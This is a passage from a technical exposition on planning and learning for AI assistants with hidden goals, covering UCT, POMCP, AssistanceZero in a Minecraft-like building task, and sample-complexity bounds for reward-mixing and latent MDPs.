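2. Expansion: add a new node for an action not yet in the tree.
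3. Simulation: estimate the new node's value by playing on with a simple default policy.
4. Backpropagation: update the averages along the path.

A common rule for selection, called UCT, picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + C · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the average total so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the node and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. With C = √2, suppose that after 100 simulations the search has tried asking 90 times, with an average of 0.78, and serving tea 10 times, with an average of 0.6. Asking scores 1.10 and serving tea scores 1.56, so the next simulation serves tea. The search keeps testing actions that look worse until it has tried them often enough.

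Silver and Veness extended this method to POMDPs in 2010 with an algorithm called POMCP. Each node in its search tree is a history of actions and observations rather than a state. At the start of each simulation, POMCP draws a hidden state from the agent's current belief. If only θ is hidden, it draws one value of θ and uses it for the whole simulation.

This removes the need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree. Suppose the assistant asks its question in 1,000 simulations and the answer is correct 80% of the time. About 600 simulations have a tea drinker, who says "tea" in 480 of them. The other 400 have a coffee drinker, who says "tea" in 80. So 560 simulations reach the node for "tea", and 480 of those, or about 86%, have a tea drinker. Bayes' rule gives the same probability. The average total for serving tea at that node therefore accounts for what the answer revealed, which QMDP ignores.

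Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning, which Guez, Silver and Dayan introduced in 2012, applies the same idea to an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities of its MDP. Each simulation draws one complete set of probabilities from the agent's belief and uses it throughout. For a fixed hidden parameter, the two methods are nearly the same. Neither needs to list the elements of Θ, so Θ can be infinite as long as the planner can sample from its belief.

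With suitable settings, both methods converge to the optimal action as the number of simulations increases, but this guarantees little for any practical number of simulations. In 2007, Coquelin and Munos constructed trees on which the time UCT needs to find the best path can grow faster than exponentially with the tree's depth. Even in problems that aren't constructed to be hard for UCT, 20 yes-or-no answers can produce about a million histories, and 10,000 simulations would miss nearly all of them.

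Silver and Veness reported good results on some very large problems, including battleship, which has about 10¹⁸ states and in which the hidden positions of the ships never change. Most shots immediately help the player decide where to shoot next, so planning only a few moves ahead can work well. The result shows that a huge set of possibilities Θ doesn't by itself make tree search fail, but it isn't evidence about problems in which information becomes valuable only after many steps.

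Sampling from the belief becomes difficult when Θ is very large. POMCP keeps the sampled values of θ that agree with what the agent has observed. If there are more possible goals than the planner can sample, all of its samples may soon conflict with the observations.

### Learning to predict the goal

*AssistanceZero* replaces these samples with a neural network's predictions. Its test environment is a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten types of block, and each player has over 20,000 possible actions, though few are valid at any one time. The hidden θ is the finished house, which has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, whereas earlier work on such games had considered fewer than 20. The reward is 1 for a block that brings the structure closer to the plan and −1 for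 one that takes it further away.

The person follows a fixed model, so the assistant faces a single-agent POMDP. The algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero's search requires the reward and the next state after each move. An assistant can't determine either, because the reward depends on the hidden θ and the next state depends on what the person does.

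AssistanceZero's network takes the history so far and produces four outputs: promising assistant actions, an estimate of the remaining reward, a prediction of the person's next action, and a prediction of the house. The search uses the action prediction to sample the person's actions and the house prediction to calculate average rewards. After each batch of episodes, training adjusts the network to match the actions the search chose, the rewards that followed, the person's actions, and the actual house.

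Because the reward is a sum over blocks, the network only has to predict the type of block at each of the 1,100 locations, rather than assign a probability to each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. If there is a 0.7 probability that an empty location should contain stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Averaging is easy for the same reason when each of a person's preferences adds its own amount to the reward. The network still has to learn how one block affects the probability of another, and its predictions are not guaranteed to match Bayes' rule.

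The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan. When the plan was hidden, most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Other assistants learned by imitation. One predicted the actions of a simulated person without seeing the plan, and another was trained further on recordings of an expert helper.

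The tests used houses that hadn't appeared in training and two different models of the person:

| Model of the person | Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |
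| Imitation with search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation with search | Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation with search | Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Turning off the search during the test made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation at each decision. The network had already learned in training what the search could contribute. The comparison with the assistant trained to imitate the expert is less conclusive, because its extra training used only nine recorded episodes.

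In one study, 16 participants each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the expert's imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the imitator at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the participant removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

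The model of the person used in training had a large effect on how well the assistants performed. Assistants trained with simulated people who pursued the reward almost optimally did worst when paired with other models of the person. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined imitation of real players with tree search. A planner that solves its POMDP perfectly can still be a poor assistant if the POMDP describes the person inaccurately.

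These experiments don't show how close AssistanceZero comes to the optimum, since nobody can compute the optimal policy for this game. The results are consistent with the hardness results. Houses are regular, and some of the work, such as digging a foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan. Each block the person places or removes gives an immediate clue to what nearby blocks should be, whereas the people in the formula games reveal nothing useful until it is too late. PPO's failure isn't evidence of worst-case hardness, because another algorithm did much better on the same task.

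The method in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* offers the optimality guarantee that AssistanceZero lacks, but it can't replace AssistanceZero here because a person choosing among about 20,000 actions can't identify one of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses in a single move.

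## Learning an unknown set of rewards from experience

The planners described so far all start with a list of candidate reward functions. The operator of a new website may have no such list and must learn from many visits what kinds of visitor there are and which pages each kind likes. In the models below, each visit is an episode of H steps that starts with a new random draw of θ.

Unlike planning, learning requires experience as well as computation. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of episodes it needs to find a policy within ε of the best one, and a faster computer doesn't reduce it. Some problems take exponentially many episodes to learn even though planning is trivial once the agent knows the candidate reward functions.

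### Why average rewards are not enough

In a reward-mixing MDP, only the reward depends on θ, and the agent sees each reward it receives. Let M be the number of possible reward functions.

In an ordinary MDP, an agent can learn the expected reward of each action by averaging the rewards it receives. When the reward function is hidden and could be one of several, the agent also needs to know how the reward for one action predicts the reward for the next. Suppose an assistant serves each person two drinks, each either tea or coffee, and earns 1 for every drink the person likes. In one town, half the people like only tea and half like only coffee. In another, people's tastes change at random between drinks, so any drink pleases them half the time. The average reward for either drink is 1/2 in both towns. In the first town, the assistant should serve tea and then switch to coffee if the person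 didn't like it, which earns 1.5 on average. In the second, no policy earns more than 1 on average.

The towns differ in how rewards in the same episode are correlated. If everyone is served two cups of tea, half the people in the first town enjoy both, compared with only a quarter in the second.

### Learning two reward functions

Kwon and colleagues showed how to recover two equally likely reward functions from such correlations. Let x stand for a state and an action taken in it, and let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities of a reward of 1 under the two functions. Write p₊(x) for their average and p₋(x) for half their difference. Let c(x, y) be the average product of the rewards at x and y, minus the product of their averages. Then

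c(x, y) = p₋(x) · p₋(y), and so p₋(x)² = c(x, y) · c(x, z) / c(y, z)

for any x, y and z with c(y, z) ≠ 0.

For example, suppose the average rewards for tea, coffee and cocoa are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, and c is −0.04 for tea and coffee, 0.06 for tea and cocoa, and −0.06 for coffee and cocoa. Then p₋ is √0.04 = 0.2 for tea, which makes it −0.2 for coffee and 0.3 for cocoa. One kind of person therefore likes the three drinks with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and the other with probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. Choosing −0.2 for tea would only swap the two kinds.

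In a larger MDP, the agent may be unable to visit both x and y in one episode, so it can't measure c(x, y) and may never recover the true reward functions. This does little harm, because a policy can't use the reward at x to choose an action at y if it never reaches both in the same episode. Kwon and colleagues' algorithm therefore focuses on combinations that some policy can reach in one episode. It explores an enlarged MDP whose state also records up to two of the state-action pairs visited in the episode, then uses linear programming to fit two reward functions to the measured correlations.

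The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to S²A² times a polynomial in H and 1/ε, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For the office robot, with 400 states and seven actions, S²A² is about 7.8 million. Kwon and colleagues also proved that, for some problems, any algorithm needs on the order of S²A²/ε² episodes.

### More than two reward functions

*Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* extends the method to any number M of reward functions with unknown probabilities. The agent now measures correlations among up to 2M − 1 rewards, or H if the episode is shorter. The number of episodes is roughly

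(SA)^(2M−1) / ε²,

times further factors that depend on H and the number of possible reward values. With three reward functions, the first factor is already about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ for the office robot.

The exponent comes from comparing the true model with a fitted one, which have 2M candidates between them. Each reward has some minimum probability across these candidates. The proof subtracts this shared part, which carries no information about θ, leaving at least one candidate with zero remaining probability for that reward. Repeating this step removes the candidates one by one. Therefore, if the two models agree on all correlations among up to 2M − 1 rewards, they agree on whole episodes of any length.

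The fitted reward functions can differ from the true ones, since a model that predicts the same episodes as the true model under every policy has the same best policy. Because the algorithm doesn't try to recover the true functions, the number of episodes it needs grows as 1/ε², whereas in the earlier result for two equally likely functions it could grow as 1/ε⁴.

Learning takes fewer episodes if θ determines every reward exactly, as when each person either likes a drink or doesn't. The exponent of SA then grows with log M instead of M, although a separate factor still grows exponentially with M.

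### Hiding a sequence of actions

The same paper proves that some reward-mixing MDPs require (SA)^Ω(√M) / ε² episodes, where Ω(√M) means at least a constant times √M. The proof hides a correct sequence of actions by matching moments, which means choosing the candidate reward functions so that all correlations except the longest look like those of fair coins.

A small version has three steps, ten actions per step and four equally likely candidates. One action at each step is correct. A wrong action pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever θ is, and the correct actions pay as follows:

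| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent takes only one or two correct actions, its rewards look exactly like three fair coin flips. Only the complete correct sequence is different, because it always gives an odd number of ones. The agent can therefore do no better than test each of the 1,000 possible sequences several times.

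An agent that knows the sequence can earn 1.75 on average, compared with 1.5 for guessing. It takes the first two correct actions, then takes the third only if the first two rewards were equal, in which case the third reward is certain to be 1.

Hiding a sequence of d actions in this way takes 2^(d−1) candidates. If the correct actions yield random rewards even when θ is known, a construction by S. Chen and Moitra (2019) needs only about d² candidates, so M candidates can hide a sequence of about √M actions. Replacing each step with a path through a tree of states can also increase the number of options per step from A to nearly SA.

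The benefit of knowing the sequence shrinks rapidly as the sequence gets longer, so the lower bound applies only when ε is below M^(−C√M) for some constant C. The bound doesn't show that a rough approximation takes as many episodes. The gap between the exponents √M and 2M − 1 is also large.

The difficulty depends on the agent seeing only the rewards of the actions it takes. If it saw the reward that every action would have given in every state, a number of episodes polynomial in M would be enough, though the known method takes exponential time.

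### When the transitions differ too

In a general latent MDP, the transitions may also depend on θ. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, proved that learning can then require on the order of (SA/M)^M / ε² episodes, even if all transitions are deterministic. Their proof also hides a sequence of actions. With three equally likely candidates, it works like this:

| Candidate | Step 1 leads to a dead end after | Step 2 leads to a dead end after | Step 3 pays |
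|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wrong action | A wrong action | 1 for the correct action |
| 2 | No action | The correct action | 0 |
| 3 | The correct action | A wrong action | 0 |

Whatever the agent does, exactly one candidate leads to a dead end at step 1, and exactly one of the other two does at step 2. Dead ends are therefore equally common for every sequence of actions, so the agent can't use them to find the correct one. With ten actions per step, it again has to search through 1,000 sequences. Only the correct sequence earns a reward, and it does so in just a third of episodes. Once the agent knows the model, planning is trivial because it just plays the correct sequence.

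For deterministic transitions, *RL for Latent MDPs* also gives an algorithm that needs about H · (SA)^M episodes, times a polynomial in M. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gives the first algorithm with a similar bound for random transitions that doesn't require the candidates to be clearly different. For a fixed number of candidates and H > 2M, the reported bound has the form poly(S, A)^M, which matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors. Earlier methods for this general case could need a number of episodes that grows as A^H.

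Reaching a state can itself be evidence about θ, so matching correlations doesn't work here. Two policies that reach the same state may do so with different mixtures of people, so the agent can't combine their data as if it came from one population. The 2024 algorithm instead keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It looks for a policy for which two of these models make different predictions, collects data with variants of that policy, and discards the models that no longer fit. It stops when the remaining models make nearly the same predictions for every policy.

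The proof bounds the number of rounds by measuring how well data from one policy cover another. In an ordinary MDP, if a new policy takes an action in some state with probability 0.5 and the old one did so with probability 0.05, the coverage coefficient is at least 10, and the old data may provide little information about the new policy. For latent MDPs, the coefficient compares the probabilities of visiting combinations of up to 2M − 1 state-action pairs under each θ.

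### Episodes long enough to identify θ

Learning is much easier if each episode contains enough evidence to identify θ. The agent can then sort its episodes by θ and learn each MDP separately. Chen and colleagues determined roughly how long the episodes must be when the candidates are δ-strongly separated, so that every step gives some evidence about θ. A number of episodes polynomial in all the parameters can be enough only if H is at least a constant times

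log(M/ε) / δ².

The proof starts from problems that hide a sequence of actions and adds decoy signals like those in their hardness proof for planning.

Chen and colleagues also gave an algorithm that needs about M²S⁴A²H⁴/ε² episodes, provided that the episode length H is at least (10 · log(MS/(εδ)) + C) / δ² for some constant C. For the office robot with ten candidates, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound on episode length is about 28 steps, ignoring its constant, and the algorithm needs episodes of at least 544 steps. Earlier methods needed either episodes much longer than SA, which is 2,800 here, or other assumptions. The bound on the number of episodes is polynomial, but at 544 steps per episode it is about 10²⁹, which is too large to be a practical guarantee.

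Experiments in *RL for Latent MDPs* show why sorting episodes can be difficult. The paper's algorithm alternated between estimating which θ produced each episode and updating its model. On random problems with seven candidates, 15 states, three actions and 30 steps, it found a good policy when it started from a roughly correct model, but could get stuck on a poor policy when it started from a random one. A separate method for finding a good starting model used a million short episodes for just three candidates and seven states. It failed when the candidates were too similar.

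### Learning θ after each episode

Suppose the person tells the assistant at the end of each episode what they wanted. This is too late to help in that episode, but the assistant can keep separate statistics for each θ. In the dead-end game, it can look only at episodes with candidate 1, where a wrong action at either of the first two steps leads straight to a dead end. It can therefore find the correct actions one at a time, with at most ten tries per step. That takes at most 30 episodes with candidate 1, or about 90 episodes in total.

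Kwon and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of episodes is then enough in general, even without separation. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried under a given θ and plans with the adjusted model.

Zhou and colleagues later reduced the dependence on the horizon. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, their algorithm's total shortfall over K episodes, compared with the best policy, is at most about

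√(M · Γ · S · A · K)

once K is large, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. The horizon affects this bound only through logarithmic factors. Zhou and colleagues also proved a lower bound of about √(MSAK), so the dependence on M is unavoidable. To bring the average shortfall below ε, the agent needs a number of episodes that grows in proportion to M, instead of exponentially with it.

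### The computation that remains

Most of these results count only episodes and leave out computation. Zhou et al. and *RL for Latent MDPs* both assume a planning oracle, a subroutine that returns a good policy for any model it is given, although exact planning in latent MDPs is PSPACE-hard. *RL for Latent MDPs* allows an approximate oracle and measures how far the agent falls short of what that oracle can achieve.

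A crude oracle is easy to build if rewards are never negative. The agent solves the MDP for each θ, then always follows whichever of these M policies has the highest average reward over all θ. This earns at least 1/M of the optimum, because at least one θ contributes at least 1/M of the average reward that an agent that knew θ would earn. Point-based value iteration is more accurate, but the time it needs to guarantee a given accuracy grows exponentially with M.

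| What the agent has to learn | Episodes | Remaining computation |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely reward functions | About S²A², times a polynomial in H and 1/ε | Polynomial time, planning included |
| M reward functions | About (SA)^(2M−1)/ε², times other factors | Fitting a model, with no efficient method known to the authors, then planning |
| M candidates with different transitions | poly(S, A)^M for fixed M | Searching for policies on which models disagree, then planning |
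| M separated candidates, long episodes | Polynomial | Searching over models and policies together |
| M candidates, with θ known after each episode | Polynomial | Planning oracle |

For many candidates, a short argument suggests that no learning algorithm can avoid the cost of planning. Someone who already knows the model can simulate as many episodes as a learning algorithm needs and then use the policy it finds. A learning algorithm that always ran in polynomial time would therefore also be a fast, randomised method for approximate planning. (This argument is a derivation, not a theorem from these papers.)

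Estimating the best value is NP-hard even for separated candidates, so separation doesn't remove this obstacle. Chen and colleagues note that longer episodes help with learning but don't make planning faster. Evidence that arrives late in an episode still helps the agent sort its data, but it can't guide actions the agent has already taken.
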